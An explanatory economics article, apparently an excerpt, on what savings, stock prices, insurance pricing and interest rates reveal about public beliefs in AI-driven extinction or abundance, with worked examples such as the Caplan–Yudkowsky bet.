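AI may still be reducing saving through the stock market. The S&P 500 index of American shares rose 80 percent between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, the rise would increase consumption by 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP. Most of this spending comes from the rich, since the wealthiest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of the shares. They may be spending more because their portfolios have grown, even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

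### People who stopped saving for retirement

Some AI researchers say they have changed their own finances. Nate Soares told the Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Such stories are good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not of how common the behaviour is, because journalists have little reason to interview worried researchers who still save for retirement.

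Stopping saving altogether also implies a much more extreme belief than thinking that catastrophe is possible. In a simple example, a person with logarithmic utility divides a fixed sum between the first and second halves of adult life, ignoring interest, impatience and other risks of dying. If the person is sure to live through both halves, the best share to keep for the second is 50 percent. With a 10 percent chance of extinction before the second half, the best share is 0.9/1.9, or 47 percent. Even a 50 percent chance lowers it only to 33 percent.

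A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction should still save almost as much as everyone else, because there is a 90 percent chance they will need the money. So paying into a pension doesn't contradict their warnings. A researcher who has stopped saving might expect AI to make everyone rich, or might own valuable shares in an AI company.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance prices seem to be more direct evidence than bond yields because insurers set them by estimating the chance of a loss. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to do so. In January 2026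 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

These exclusions concern lawsuits over things like defamation by a chatbot or bad advice from an AI agent, and they don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. An insurer may refuse to cover a risk because it can't estimate the probability, or because too many customers could suffer the same loss at once.

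Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million through a faulty AI agent. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering them all can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

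To be sure of paying, the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve. If its investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to raise its premiums by $500 million, to $600 million. Someone who divided the premiums by the cover would infer a 6 percent chance of failure, although the insurer believes it is 1 percent. This is probably part of why Chicago's airport paid so much for terrorism cover after September 2001. The price of insurance against a large AI accident would likewise overstate the insurer's estimate of how likely one is, possibly by a lot.

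Insurance against extinction can have no price. A policy that pays $1 billion after everyone has died is worth nothing to the buyer, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, and no insurer would be left to pay it. Andrews and Farboodi assume that every other asset is also worth nothing after extinction.

Someone who bets that humanity will go extinct has to receive the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This was in effect a 13-year loan at a real interest rate of 5.5 percent. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 1 percent, the bet was worthwhile for him only if he thought the chance of the world ending before 2030 was above about 43 percent. Both men may have valued the publicity more than the money, but the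 bet shows why economists look for fear of extinction in interest rates rather than insurance premiums.

### Which beliefs could show up in prices

The table sets out roughly what different beliefs would do if most people held them, according to the models above.

| Widespread belief | Long-term real rates | Share prices | Household saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely soon | Up | Down | Down |
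| AI will soon make nearly everyone much richer | Up | Unclear | Down |
| AI will enrich its owners at workers' expense | Down if workers can buy only safe assets, up if everyone can compete for capital | Probably up | Up |
| AI will cause a disaster that most people survive | Down | Unclear | Up |

No row matches all the evidence. Falling yields around AI releases fit the third and fourth rows, but a low saving rate fits the first two. This may be because different people drive bond yields and the saving rate. A pension fund that buys Treasury bonds may have thought hard about AI, while a family that saves less may be struggling to pay for groceries.

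Share prices are particularly hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues explain that rapid growth would increase companies' profits but also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. Investors who bought into Anthropic's share sale could still have taken the company's warning about extinction seriously. A 10 percent chance of extinction would reduce the value of the shares by about a tenth, and a buyer who expects enormous profits if humanity survives may still find them cheap.

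Markets would most clearly reveal a widespread conviction that extinction or shared abundance is only a few years away, because it would push real interest rates far above 3 percent. Investors as a group evidently don't have that conviction. A finance ministry that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent over the next decade can learn very little from this. Investors who agreed with the ministry would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the ten-year rate if they thought the catastrophe would cause extinction, and might lower the rate if they thought they would survive it.

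Officials who want to use the bond market as a warning could compare real interest rates over different periods. If investors feared extinction mainly within the next ten years, the ten-year rate would rise about three times as much as the 30-year rate, whereas an expectation of permanently faster growth would raise both about equally. But a central bank that raises short-term rates to fight inflation can also push the ten-year rate up more than the 30-year rate, so officials would still have to ask investors what they were worried about.
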